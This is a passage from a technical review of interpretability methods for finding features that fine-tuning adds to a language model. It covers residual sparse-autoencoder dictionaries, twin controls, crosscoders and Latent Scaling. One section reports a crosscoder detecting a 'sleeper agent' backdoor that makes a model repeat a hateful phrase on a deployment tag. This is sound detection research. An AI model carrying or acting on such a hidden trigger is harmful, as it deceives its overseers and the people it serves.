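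The new SAE is trained to reproduce $e$, but its encoder reads the full activation $x$. Because both SAEs take the same input, an analyst can join their latents into one wider SAE and run it in a single pass. Reading $x$ also affects which errors the new latents can fix. In the toy example, the old SAE missed the French feature at strength 0.8 and reconstructed it perfectly at strength 3. A new latent that fires on French at 0.8 will also fire at 3, where there is no error to correct, so another latent pointing the opposite way would have to cancel it. A missing direction such as the third axis needs only one latent. The design should therefore favor missing directions over threshold mistakes, which suits a search for new features. This is an inference from the form of the encoder, and the paper has no experiment on it.

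### What it recovered on unfamiliar text

Koriagin and colleagues read the residual stream of two base models after the 24th block. For Qwen-2.5-7B they trained their own general SAE on educational web pages, with 50 latents active per token. For Llama-3.1-8B they used a public SAE from the Llama Scope collection. They then trained a residual dictionary of 1,024 latents, with five active per token, on a billion tokens from each domain. In both cases they trained with BatchTopK and switched to fixed thresholds afterward.

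In the table below, the loss is the model's next-token loss with the SAE's output spliced in. The share recovered is calculated from the paper's EV figures.

| Text | Model | EV, old SAE alone | EV, with residual dictionary | Share of leftover recovered | Loss, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Qwen | 0.571 | 0.716 | 34% | 0.935, 0.767 |
| Chemistry | Llama | 0.551 | 0.702 | 34% | 1.208, 0.995 |
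| Russian | Qwen | 0.455 | 0.725 | 50% | 4.716, 2.060 |
| Russian | Llama | 0.657 | 0.713 | 16% | 2.538, 2.411 |
| UN debates | Qwen | 0.693 | 0.774 | 26% | 2.464, 2.279 |
| UN debates | Llama | 0.668 | 0.756 | 27% | 2.350, 2.240 |

The paper gives the gain for chemistry on Qwen as 25%, which is the rise of 0.145 divided by the old EV of 0.571. For someone studying the error, the better denominator is what the old SAE left unexplained:

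$$\frac{0.716 - 0.571}{1 - 0.571} = \frac{0.145}{0.429} \approx 0.34.$$

About a third of the leftover was learnable by a small dictionary, and two thirds remained.

The gains vary mostly because of how well the old SAE already did on each text. Russian gained far more on Qwen than on Llama because the Llama SAE was already much better at Russian. In tests on six other languages, Japanese went from 0.348 to 0.695, and the other five started between 0.510 and 0.568 and ended between 0.733 and 0.748. On general web text the Qwen SAE scores 0.719 by itself, so the residual dictionary brought most unfamiliar text to about the level that the old SAE reaches on familiar text. It may have repaired the mismatch in text and left the ordinary error of SAEs, although a budget of five latents per token would also limit the gain.

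The losses are harder to interpret because they all come from a model with an SAE spliced in. The loss for Russian falls from 4.716 to 2.060, but without the intact model's loss for comparison, it is unclear how much damage remains.

On general web text, adding a residual dictionary changed explained variance by less than 1% and raised the average number of active latents by at most one, so the new latents rarely fired outside their domain. This also matters for fine-tuned models, because a latent that fires on everything is hard to connect to a particular change in behavior.

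### Comparison with other ways to extend a dictionary

An analyst could instead add 1,024 new latents to the old SAE and train only those on the ordinary reconstruction objective (an extended SAE), or fine-tune the whole SAE on the new domain. Koriagin and colleagues compared their method with both on Qwen, and with a hybrid they call stitching, which fine-tunes the whole SAE, picks out the 1,024 latents that moved the most, and inserts them into the original. Each method trained on the same number of tokens. The table gives EV on each domain, with L0 in brackets. They tried two ways to initialize the extended SAE on UN debates, and the table shows the better result.

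| Method | Chemistry | Russian | UN debates | General web text (EV only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old SAE alone | 0.571 (47) | 0.455 (57) | 0.693 (56) | 0.719 |
| Residual dictionary | 0.716 (52) | 0.725 (62) | 0.774 (61) | 0.719 |
| Extended SAE | 0.726 (56) | 0.741 (71) | 0.774 (64) | 0.708 to 0.716 |
| Stitching | 0.590 (49) | 0.505 (60) | 0.703 (57) | 0.702 to 0.719 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.837 (50) | 0.829 (50) | 0.850 (50) | 0.448 to 0.517 |

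The extended SAE matched or beat residual training on reconstruction in every domain, though it used more latents, and full fine-tuning did far better than both. The LessWrong post *domain specific saes* reports a similar result for school and college subjects. Both a general SAE fine-tuned on the subject and an SAE trained directly on it recovered slightly more loss than a general SAE plus a residual one, and the post recommends fine-tuning for anyone who cares only about loss recovered.

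Full fine-tuning recovered 62% of the leftover error on chemistry, 69% on Russian and 51% on UN debates. The residual dictionary recovered between half and three quarters as much. Because of its small size and budget, it therefore missed much of what a dictionary could have learned, so a feature's absence from a residual dictionary is only weak evidence that the error doesn't contain it.

In exchange, the analyst gets a separate list of only 1,024 new latents to read, and every old label still refers to the same direction because the original dictionary is frozen. After full fine-tuning, any latent may have changed its meaning, and the drop on general text (from 0.719 to about 0.5) suggests that many did. Someone then has to work out which changes are interesting.

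Freezing the old SAE may also keep some new features from being blended into its latents. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a mathematical account of which features an optimal dictionary can leave in its error. If one feature occurs only when another does, as "labrador" occurs only with "dog", an optimal dictionary with a "dog" latent has to blend the labrador direction into it, even if the two directions are orthogonal. Suppose fine-tuning adds a refusal feature that is active only on harmful requests, and the old SAE has a latent for harmful requests. Retraining the whole SAE would push that latent toward a mixture of the two. A frozen latent can't move, so the refusal direction stays in the error, where a residual dictionary can learn it. Blending can still happen inside the residual dictionary, for example if it has a general latent for "the assistant is replying".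 The theory does not cover transfer between models, so applying it here is an inference.

The stitching in this comparison differs from the method of the same name in Leask and colleagues. They inserted latents from a larger SAE, trained independently on the same activations, and removed the old latents that the new ones resembled. By repeating this, they moved from a GPT-2 SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288, and reconstruction improved on average at each stage. Koriagin and colleagues suggest that their version may have scored poorly because most of the latents that changed had started out representing general text, and so failed to capture new features. The scores in the table are not evidence against the method of Leask and colleagues, because it takes its latents from a separate SAE.

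### How many latents and how much text

Koriagin and colleagues varied the residual dictionary's budget on UN debates:

| New latents active per token ($k$) | EV on UN debates | L0 on UN debates | L0 on general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.774 | 61 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.781 | 66 | 52 |
| 20 | 0.788 | 76 | 56 |
| 50 | 0.798 | 106 | 72 |

Increasing the budget tenfold raised EV by only 0.024 and made the new latents much less specific to the domain. At $k=50$, an average of 22 extra latents fired on general web text, where they improved EV by 0.002. A small budget is better for finding new features, because most of what a larger one adds has little to do with the domain.

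A residual dictionary trained on too few tokens can worsen the reconstruction of general text even after its domain score levels off, so the paper recommends tracking both scores. According to the paper's text, training on fewer than 100 million tokens could cut EV on general text by up to 31%, and the interference became minimal only after 200 million. The plot's caption instead puts the threshold for this harm at 50 million tokens. Because the two thresholds disagree, 200 million is the safer minimum. If the 31% is relative to the starting value, general-text EV would have fallen from 0.719 to about 0.50. On a fine-tuned model, an undertrained residual dictionary would have latents that fire on many kinds of text, and an analyst could easily mistake them for a broad effect of fine-tuning.

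### Whether the latents mean anything

Koriagin and colleagues scored interpretability by having a language model describe each latent from examples of text that activate it. In the detection test, a model uses the description to predict which other texts activate the latent. In the fuzzing test, a model uses the description to judge whether the highlighted words in a text are the ones that activated the latent. The residual latents averaged 0.75 on detection and 0.68 on fuzzing, against 0.67 and 0.64 for a random sample of the old latents.

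However, they scored the residual latents on chemistry text and the old latents on general web pages. Chemistry text is narrower and more regular, which could make descriptions easier or harder to apply, so the gap in scores may partly come from the difference in text. The scores do support the weaker claim that most residual latents are about as readable as ordinary ones.

They also looked for the old latents closest to five chosen chemistry latents. The nearest neighbors of a latent for oxygen in chemical contexts were about numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk, so no single old latent covered it. A latent for energy values in chemistry was less clearly new, since its closest neighbor was about chemical reactions. Across the UN debates dictionary, residual latents had lower cosine similarity to old latents than the extended or stitched ones did. However, several old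 latents combined could still represent the same features, as they did for the diagonal feature in the toy example.

### A second dictionary finds latents even when nothing has changed

In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) trained chains of SAEs, keeping the model and text the same. They used boosting, in which the first SAE learns to reconstruct the activations and each later SAE learns to reconstruct the error that remains. Unlike in SAE Boost, each later SAE takes this error as input and keeps its decoder bias. The SAEs therefore have to run in order and can't be merged into a single pass.

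The experiments used 800 million tokens of general text for three small models. On Gemma 2 2B, the first SAE was tuned to an explained variance of about 0.90. A chain of eight SAEs reached 0.995, while a single SAE with the same total number of latents reached 0.948. The chain's latents were about as interpretable as the single SAE's, with automated scores of 0.814 and 0.805. On Pythia-160M, the first SAE had a latent for general programming concepts, and the last had one for particular terms such as "syntax error" and "Java".

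An analyst who trains a residual dictionary on a chat model and finds a clear latent for apologies can't yet attribute it to post-training, because the base model's leftover error may contain the same latent.

### Adapting the recipe to a fine-tuned model

Searches of arXiv and the web turned up no study that trains a residual dictionary on the error a source dictionary leaves in a fine-tuned model. The closest work on modified models retrains or refits a whole dictionary. For example, *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) takes a base language model's SAE and continues training all of it on a version of that model that also processes images.

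There is some evidence that fine-tuning leaves traces in the SAE's error. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* describes detectors that predict whether a document was in a model's fine-tuning data. In ten pairings of models and SAEs, across six architecture families, detectors did better when they read the SAE's error than when they read its reconstruction. Text length, word content and vector size did not explain the difference. But this trace could be spread thinly over many directions, and a supervised detector can pick up a pattern that a dictionary trained on the error would never learn as a separate latent.

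The recipe below is therefore partly an extrapolation, and the last column shows which parts.

| Choice | Suggestion | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder input | The target model's activation $x_T$ | Inference |
| Training target | The old dictionary's error on $x_T$, minus the average error | Using the error: tested on new text. Subtracting the average: inference |
| Size | 1,024 latents, five active per token | Tested on new text |
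| Length | At least 200 million tokens | Tested on new text |
| Text | Conversations from datasets, the target model's own responses, and some web pages | Inference |
| Control | Twin residual dictionaries trained on the source model's error | Inference |

Fine-tuning can shift every activation by roughly the same vector. In the toy example, suppose it adds $(0,0,0.5)$ at every token. The old SAE can't represent this shift, and a residual dictionary with no decoder bias has to keep one latent active at every token to correct it, which uses a fifth of a budget of five active latents. The analyst should instead calculate the average error in advance, subtract it from the training target, and report it separately as a finding about the model. The analyst should do the same for the source model.

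**Which tokens to use.** Training on squared error assigns latents to wherever the error is large, and in chat models much of that error is on formatting tokens. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes a check of a base-model SAE on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. The unexplained share was 0.87 at the final formatting token and 0.34 on ordinary content. The check used only five prompts, three of them identical, and the paper calls it "indicative, not a measurement". At those rates, if formatting tokens made up 5% of a conversation and varied as much as the others, they would account for about 12% of the error. BatchTopK makes this worse because it allows more latents to be active on tokens that are hard to reconstruct. One option is to train one dictionary with formatting tokens and one without. Latents that appear only in the first are probably about formatting.

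Tokens with outlier activations can dominate the objective in the same way. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the unexplained share of whole activations with the unexplained share of the part outside their direction of greatest variance. For one GPT-2 dictionary, the ratio was 10.9, and it fell to 1.03 after normalization. The analyst should remove these tokens or normalize the activations before training, and treat both models the same way.

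The target model's own responses have drawbacks as training text. Chat models repeat themselves, and if thousands of refusals open with the same five words, the dictionary may learn the phrase instead of the decision to refuse. Limiting the number of responses per prompt and removing near-duplicates should help. The responses are also unfamiliar to the source model. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that unfamiliar inputs need more latents and often leave a larger error, so part of the source model's error on these responses may come only from their unfamiliarity. Conversations that neither model wrote avoid this problem and can serve as a comparison. Including some web pages, perhaps a fifth of the text, helps to identify latents that fire everywhere.

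### The twin dictionary

The most important control is a second residual dictionary, trained on the source model's error over the same tokens, with the same size, sparsity, normalization and training length. Only latents in the target model's residual dictionary that have no counterpart in the control are candidates for features that fine-tuning added.

The twin is necessary because most of the target model's error also appears on the source model. In the invented example from the previous section, the old dictionary left 0.47 of the variance unexplained on the target model and 0.35 on the source for the same conversations, an excess of 0.12. If the residual dictionary divided its 1,024 latents in proportion to the error, about 260 would concern the excess, and the other 760 or so would describe things that the old dictionary also misses on the source model.

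The analyst can check whether a latent has a counterpart by comparing its decoder direction and the tokens on which it fires. The tokens are comparable because both models read the same text. The cutoff for comparing directions has to suit the dictionaries. Leask and colleagues, for example, used a cosine cutoff of 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma Scope. A cutoff copied from another paper could label nearly every latent as new, or nearly none.

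Random variation between training runs is a more serious difficulty. Gadgil and colleagues trained each of their ensembles five times with different random seeds and, for every latent, found the most similar latent in the other four runs. The average best cosine similarity was 0.58 for the eight-SAE chain on Gemma 2 2B and 0.27 for the single large SAE. The runs used the same model and text, so many latents lacked a close match only by chance. A small residual dictionary might be more or less stable, but nobody has measured this.

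A mismatch between two dictionaries is almost impossible to interpret without knowing how much dictionaries vary between training runs. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* reports a cosine similarity of 0.071 in its comparison of dictionaries. The study had no pair of SAEs trained independently on the base model, which it lists as a limitation, so the low figure could come from the adapters or from ordinary variation between runs.

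An analyst can measure the chance rate by training several residual dictionaries on the target model with different seeds. Suppose 600 of the 1,024 latents from one run reappear in a second run. The other 424 are too unstable to support a claim either way. If 45 of the 600 are missing from a third target run and 130 are missing from a source twin, then about 85 more are missing from the source twin than chance would predict. The analyst can't yet tell which of the 130 they are.

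Training three source twins and keeping only latents that are missing from all of them narrows this down. If each twin independently had a 7.5% chance of missing a stable latent, on average only 0.25 of the 600 would be missing from all three by accident. The real number would be higher because some features are hard to learn every time, so the misses won't be independent. To measure how much higher, the analyst could train a fourth, fifth and sixth target run and count how many of the 600 are missing from all three of those. The extra runs add little compute because the dictionaries are small. Most of the compute goes to running the two language models, and every dictionary can learn from the same stored activations.

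### Where the twin gives the wrong answer

A twin can lack a latent for a feature that the source model has. The training benefit of a latent is roughly $p\,a^2$, where $p$ is the share of tokens on which the feature is active and $a$ is the feature's typical strength in the error. If fine-tuning makes a feature three times as strong, that benefit rises ninefold. The feature may have been too weak to get one of the 1,024 latents in the source twin, but it easily gets one in the target's dictionary, so it looks new. One remedy is to make the source twins larger than the target's dictionary, perhaps 4,096 latents against 1,024, so that weak features are more likely to get a latent. Another is to test each candidate directly on the source model's activations, as Latent Scaling does.

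A feature's counterpart can also be split across several latents. The source twin might have one latent for apologies and another for mentions of rules, while the target's dictionary has a single latent for apologetic refusals. Neither source latent would have a high cosine similarity with the target latent. Before calling a latent unmatched, the analyst can check whether the sum of two or three latents from the twin reproduces its direction. If it does, fine-tuning may only have made those features occur together more often.

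An alternative is to put the source twin to work before training on the target. The analyst freezes the old dictionary and the source twin, subtracts both of their outputs from the target's activation, and trains a new dictionary on what remains:

$$e' = x_T - \hat{x}_T - \hat{e}_S(x_T),$$

where $\hat{e}_S$ is the source twin applied to the target's activation. This is one more round of boosting, and it means the new dictionary no longer spends most of its latents on shared failures. However, anything the source twin missed will still be in $e'$, and as Gadgil and colleagues showed, each further round finds more latents regardless. The analyst would still need the same round on the source model as a control. Nobody has compared the two designs. Matching seems easier to check, because the analyst can look at each pair of latents, but stacking may be better for rare features that would otherwise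 lose the competition for latents.

The analyst can measure how rare a feature can be before this method misses it. With 1,024 latents and five active per token, the average latent fires on about 0.5% of tokens. A feature on 0.1% of tokens has to be about 2.2 times as strong as one that fires at the average rate to reduce the squared error by the same amount. To find the limit, the analyst can add a random direction to the target's activations at a known strength on a known set of tokens, then train the residual dictionary again. Repeating this at several strengths and frequencies shows which planted features get a latent.

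## Finding latents exclusive to one model with a crosscoder

Comparing a residual dictionary with its twin means matching latents from separate training runs, and many latents lack a match only by chance. A crosscoder avoids this matching because it is a single dictionary trained on both models at once. Each latent has one strength per token and two decoder directions, one for each model, so the analyst only compares the two directions. A crosscoder can also find features that leave no error, such as the diagonal one in the toy example. However, it requires a full training run on both models' activations, and its latents start out unlabeled.

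The training objective can produce many latents whose source direction has almost no length, so such a latent is not necessarily a feature that fine-tuning introduced.

### The training objective

At each token the crosscoder reads the source activation $x_S$ and the target activation $x_T$ from the same layer. It computes one strength per latent, then uses that strength in two reconstructions:

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^S\cdot x_S + e_j^T\cdot x_T + b_j\big), \qquad \hat{x}_S = b_S + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^S, \qquad \hat{x}_T = b_T + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^T.$$

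ReLU sets negative values to zero, $e_j^S$ and $e_j^T$ are the latent's encoder weights, and $d_j^S$ and $d_j^T$ are its decoder directions. Unlike in an ordinary SAE, these directions can have any length. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic, with a loss that for two models is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x_S-\hat{x}_S\rVert^2 + \lVert x_T-\hat{x}_T\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j\big(\lVert d_j^S\rVert + \lVert d_j^T\rVert\big).$$

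The last term is an L1 penalty, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. Each active latent adds to it in proportion to its activation strength and the lengths of its directions.

Exclusive latents are possible because the penalty adds the lengths of the two directions separately. An alternative is to stack the two directions into one long vector and penalize its length, $\sqrt{\lVert d^S\rVert^2+\lVert d^T\rVert^2}$. If a latent's target direction has length 1, giving it a source direction of length 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum but only 0.005 to the stacked length, so the stacked penalty rarely pushes a short direction all the way to zero. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a later Anthropic note by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that the stacked penalty does not produce exclusive latents. Lindsey and colleagues recommend the stacked penalty when exclusivity is unimportant, because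 it gives a better trade-off between error and the total number of active latents.

### Comparing the two lengths

The usual measure is the relative norm difference. In the form that Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use, it is

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{norm}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert d^T\rVert - \lVert d^S\rVert}{\max(\lVert d^T\rVert, \lVert d^S\rVert)} + 1\right).$$

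A value of 0 means that the target direction has zero length, 0.5 means that the two directions are equally long, and 1 means that the source direction has zero length. Minder and colleagues count latents with values from 0 to 0.1 as exclusive to the source model, from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and from 0.9 to 1 as exclusive to the target.

These cut-offs are looser than they look. If the source direction is $r$ times as long as the target direction, then $\Delta_{\mathrm{norm}} = 1 - r/2$, so a latent at 0.9 still has a source direction a fifth as long as its target direction. The two directions of a shared latent can differ in length by up to 20%, and latents between the two groups are unclassified. Other papers divide the target length by the sum of the two lengths. On that scale, a latent at 0.9 has a source direction 11% as long as its target direction, so an analyst should convert both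 measures to $r$ before comparing counts from different papers.

A latent whose source direction has zero length can be read as introduced by fine-tuning. If the source model lacks a concept, a source direction for it adds to the penalty and reconstructs nothing, so training shrinks it to zero. Lindsey and colleagues had seen something similar inside a single model. They trained a crosscoder on the activations before an MLP step and on the step's output, and the relative lengths fell into three clusters. They read the latents that appeared only in the output as newly computed features, so it was natural to read target-exclusive latents as new features too.

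They presented the work as preliminary and said that comparing models this way produced many features they did not understand. The argument also explains only why an absent concept leads to a zero length. It doesn't show that a zero length implies an absent concept, which is what an analyst needs.

### Exclusive latents that fire on everything

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with a version of it fine-tuned only to be helpful. The exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many were polysemantic, meaning they fired on unrelated kinds of text.

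To find out why, they built synthetic activations with known features. With 450 features and 4,096 latents, exclusive and shared latents fired equally often. With 700 features and 1,024 latents, the exclusive ones fired more often, which suggests that competition for latents is the cause. Suppose that each time a latent fires, it lowers the error by 5 and adds 3 to the penalty for each model that uses it. A shared latent then lowers the loss by 4 and an exclusive one by 2. When latents are scarce, an exclusive latent has to fire more often to lower the loss as much as a shared one, and it can do that by combining several features.

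They fixed this by setting aside a small group of latents that both models must share, with identical decoder directions, and applying only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual sparsity penalty to them. A group of about 10,000 out of 250,000 latents worked well. The lower penalty lets these latents fire often, so they capture much of what the models have in common and leave less for the other latents to represent. After the change, exclusive latents fired about as often as shared latents had before it, and most were interpretable. In the comparison of the base and helpful-only models, the exclusive latents concerned tool use and chatbot behavior.

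The same fix worked on a "sleeper agent", a model with a known backdoor that makes it repeat a hateful phrase whenever a deployment tag appears in its input. Most of the exclusive latents in this comparison were interpretable, and about 90% related to the phrase or the tag. This is a favorable test because the planted behavior is so distinctive.

Even after the fix, the two models had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, though there is no obvious reason for fine-tuning to delete as many features as it adds. The interpretable ones also fired in similar contexts in both models, so the base model seemed to have its own "exclusive" chatbot features. Training on text without any chat transcripts cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20% but left them evenly split between the models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the symmetry in synthetic data only when they let both models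 have the same features but activate them on partly different tokens. Some exclusive latents may therefore come in pairs that represent one shared feature.

The number of exclusive latents can differ between the two models. A crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B released with *Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper* has 265 latents exclusive to the chat model and 98 exclusive to the base model.

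### Complete Shrinkage

Minder and colleagues found two ways the L1 penalty can make a feature look exclusive to one model when both have it. In one, which they call Complete Shrinkage, the feature is weaker in the source model, and the penalty removes the feature's direction in that model.

Suppose the French feature has the same direction in both models, with strength 0.9 in the source and 3 in the target. Let $B$ and $A$ be the amounts that a latent contributes to the two reconstructions, that is, its strength times the length of each decoder direction. On a French token the loss is

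$$(0.9-B)^2 + (3-A)^2 + \lambda(A+B),$$

and the best values are $B = \max(0,\ 0.9-\lambda/2)$ and $A = 3-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 2$, the latent contributes 2 to the target's reconstruction and nothing to the source's. Its relative norm difference is exactly 1, although fine-tuning only strengthened a feature that already existed. The missing 0.9 sits in the source model's reconstruction error.

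### Latent Decoupling

In Latent Decoupling, the source reconstruction contains the feature through a different latent. Suppose both models represent apologies along the same direction, with strength 2 whenever the feature is active. Out of 100 tokens, the feature is active in both models on 60, only in the target on 25, and only in the source on 15.

| Arrangement | Latents | Total activations | L1 penalty (with $\lambda=1$) |
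|---|---|---|---|
| One shared latent and one exclusive to each model | 3 | 60 + 25 + 15 = 100 | 240 + 50 + 30 = 320 |
| One latent exclusive to each model | 2 | 85 + 75 = 160 | 170 + 150 = 320 |

Both arrangements reconstruct the activations perfectly at the same penalty, but the one without a shared latent leaves a latent free for something else. An analyst who finds that arrangement will see a target-exclusive latent for apologies that fires on 85 tokens, even though the source model also has the feature on 60 of them.

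In their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs fired mostly in different contexts, and a few almost never fired strongly at the same time. In those cases, the two models seem to represent a concept in the same way but use it on different text, which is a real difference between them but not a new direction.

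### Latent Scaling

Latent Scaling tests for both artefacts by asking how much of a latent's target direction each model's activations contain. For latent $j$, let $f_i$ be its strength at token $i$ and $d$ its target direction. Given some vector $y_i$ for each token, the test finds the multiple $\beta$ of the latent that fits those vectors best:

$$\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f_i d - y_i\rVert^2 = \min_\beta\Big[\beta^2\lVert d\rVert^2\sum_i f_i^2 - 2\beta\sum_i f_i\,(d\cdot y_i) + \sum_i\lVert y_i\rVert^2\Big].$$

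Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,(d\cdot y_i)}{\lVert d\rVert^2\sum_i f_i^2}.$$

This needs no further training, only two running sums over the text for each latent. The analyst computes it with four choices of $y$:

- **Errors.** For each model, $y$ is the activation minus the reconstruction by all the other latents. Leaving latent $j$ out means that its own contribution shows up in the error. The error ratio is $\nu^\varepsilon = \beta^{\varepsilon,S}/\beta^{\varepsilon,T}$.
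- **Reconstructions.** For each model, $y$ is the full reconstruction. The reconstruction ratio is $\nu^r = \beta^{r,S}/\beta^{r,T}$.

In the French example, the latent contributes 2 to the target's reconstruction. The source error contains 0.9, so $\beta^{\varepsilon,S} = 0.45$. The target error without this latent is 3, so $\beta^{\varepsilon,T} = 1.5$, and the error ratio is 0.3, the true ratio of the strengths. In the apology example, the source reconstruction contains the feature on 60 of the latent's 85 tokens, so the reconstruction ratio is 60/85, or 0.71. Each ratio misses the artefact that the other one catches:

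| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| French feature, stronger after fine-tuning (Complete Shrinkage) | 0.3 | 0 |
| Apologies, split between two latents (Latent Decoupling) | 0 | 0.71 |
| Refusal on a new third axis | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal on the reused second axis | 0 | 0 |

Minder and colleagues count a latent as target-specific (in their words, chat-specific) if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The second limit is higher because latents overlap a little, so even a new direction shows up faintly in the source reconstruction. For comparison, they also compute the ratios for a sample of latents that both models share.

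A latent can pass these limits even if the source model has some of the feature. If the French feature had strength 0.5 in the source model, its latent would have an error ratio of 0.17 and would pass. The apology latent would also pass if the source model had the feature on only 40 of the 85 tokens, which would give a ratio of 0.47.

The last row of the table is a bigger problem. If the model starts writing along the old second axis when it refuses, the source activations contain nothing along that axis at those tokens. A latent that fires only there passes both checks, even though its direction is old. Minder and colleagues list as a limitation that their method can't separate new features from old ones that now activate on different text. Latent Scaling uses only the tokens where the latent fires, so separating the two requires searching for the same direction elsewhere in the source model's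 activations.

### The Gemma 2 2B experiment

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, at layer 13 of 26. Each had 73,728 latents and learned from 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million tokens of conversations. One used an L1 penalty, and the other used BatchTopK, which ranked latents by $f_j(\lVert d_j^S\rVert + \lVert d_j^T\rVert)$ and did not penalize decoder norms. They tuned both crosscoders to an L0 of about 100.

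| | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive to the chat model | 3,176 | 134 |
| Exclusive to the base model | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| EV on held-out text | 84.4% | 87.6% |

Most of the 3,176 latents from the L1 crosscoder fail the Latent Scaling limits. Many have reconstruction ratios in the same range as shared latents, which suggests Latent Decoupling, and error ratios run up to about 0.5, which suggests Complete Shrinkage. The BatchTopK crosscoder's exclusive latents mostly pass, with error ratios near zero and reconstruction ratios that do not overlap with those of shared latents.

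The BatchTopK crosscoder finds more new features than the L1 crosscoder, even though only 134 of its latents have a relative norm difference above 0.9, compared with 3,176 for L1. Minder and colleagues compared the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 latents with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that have the highest relative norm difference. Whatever limit they set for the two ratios, more of the BatchTopK latents fell below it. Many of these latents must have a relative norm difference of 0.9 or less. For a BatchTopK crosscoder, it is therefore better to rank latents by relative norm difference and then run Latent Scaling than to keep only those above 0.9.

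Ranking latents by relative norm difference is informative in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where this measure has an absolute correlation of 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. Latents more exclusive to the chat model should have lower ratios. The agreement is poor in the L1 crosscoder, where the 100 latents with the lowest error ratios are scattered widely through the ranking.

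The two toy examples suggest why BatchTopK does better. Without a penalty on length, the best source contribution for the French feature is its true strength of 0.9, so nothing pushes it to zero. For apologies, splitting the feature between two exclusive latents takes 160 activations, while the arrangement with a shared latent takes 100. The L1 penalty is the same either way, but BatchTopK allows a fixed number of activations, so the split wastes 60 of them. The arrangement with a shared latent needs an extra latent, so a very small dictionary might still split the feature. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found no exclusive latent with a near-duplicate among the shared or base-exclusive ones.

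Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B and found the same pattern. They also applied Latent Scaling to the independently trained Gemma crosscoder with 265 chat-exclusive latents, which used an L1 penalty too. About 18% of those latents had reconstruction ratios typical of shared latents (inside the central 95% of their range), and the error ratios were even higher than in their own L1 crosscoder. The problem is therefore not specific to one training run. All of these models are small by current standards, and they make no firm claims about larger ones.

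An analyst who already has an L1 crosscoder can still use it, because Latent Scaling picks out a subset of its exclusive latents that are about as interpretable as the BatchTopK ones. High firing frequency is also a useful warning sign in the L1 crosscoder. Frequency had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the error ratio, so the exclusive latents that fired most often tended to be the least trustworthy. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, exclusive latents also tended to fire more often than shared ones, but frequency was unrelated to the ratios.

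**Training settings.** Minder and colleagues describe the starting length of the decoder directions as crucial. They used 0.05 for the L1 crosscoder and 1.0 for the BatchTopK crosscoder. For Llama 3.1 8B, the BatchTopK crosscoder needed a starting length of 0.3, and they gradually lowered its budget from 1,000 active latents to 200 over the first 5,000 steps so that fewer latents would go permanently silent. For Gemma, training one crosscoder took about 10 hours on an A100 GPU, collecting activations took 8 hours per model on the faster H100, and Latent Scaling took 6 hours. All the experiments together took about 180 H100 hours, which a small group could afford.

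### What the surviving latents represent

Minder and colleagues read text that activated each latent, guessed what the latent represented, and tested the guess on prompts they wrote. Several of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 chat-exclusive latents concern refusal, and they respond to different triggers. The table shows the peak activation of four of these refusal latents on four short messages.

| Latent's apparent meaning | Request for bomb instructions | Complaint that men are evil | Dislike of French people | Question about painful sex |
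|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for harmful instructions | 76 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stereotypes about a group | 0 | 54 | 48 | 0 |
| Harmful content in the message | 77 | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| Sensitive topic in general | 65 | 55 | 44 | 42 |

Labeling all the refusal-related latents "refusal" would hide the differences between them. One fires after the model has refused, so it probably tracks the state of the conversation rather than the reason for refusing. Two latents respond to false information in the user's message, and one responds to personal questions about experiences, emotions and preferences, most strongly when the user asks Gemma about itself. Others respond to jokes, requests to summarize or rewrite something, the length of answer the user wants, and questions the model lacks the information to answer.

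The researchers chose these examples, and four prompts are too few to establish what a latent means. The automated evidence is broader. Minder and colleagues used a stricter version of the detection test, in which the text that doesn't activate a latent resembles the text that does. The BatchTopK latents scored about equally well whatever their ratios, while the L1 latents with the highest ratios scored much worse.

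About 40% of the 134 latents fire mainly on template tokens, and 67% have at least a third of their activations there. The latent that fires after a refusal has 97% of its activations on template tokens.

Some of these latents may represent only the new chat format, and Latent Scaling would not filter them out. However, many of them depend on the content of the message. For example, one of the false-information latents fires mostly on template tokens, but only when the user has said something untrue. The chat model seems to store conclusions about the message at these tokens, so discarding every latent that fires there would remove real findings. A better test is to keep the template fixed and vary the message. A latent that fires regardless of the message probably represents the format.

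For the Llama models, Minder and colleagues replaced several template tokens with ordinary strings such as line breaks, because the models' embeddings for the original tokens were very unusual. This makes the two models' inputs easier to compare, but the chat model then receives a format slightly different from the one it was trained on.

### Building exclusivity into the crosscoder

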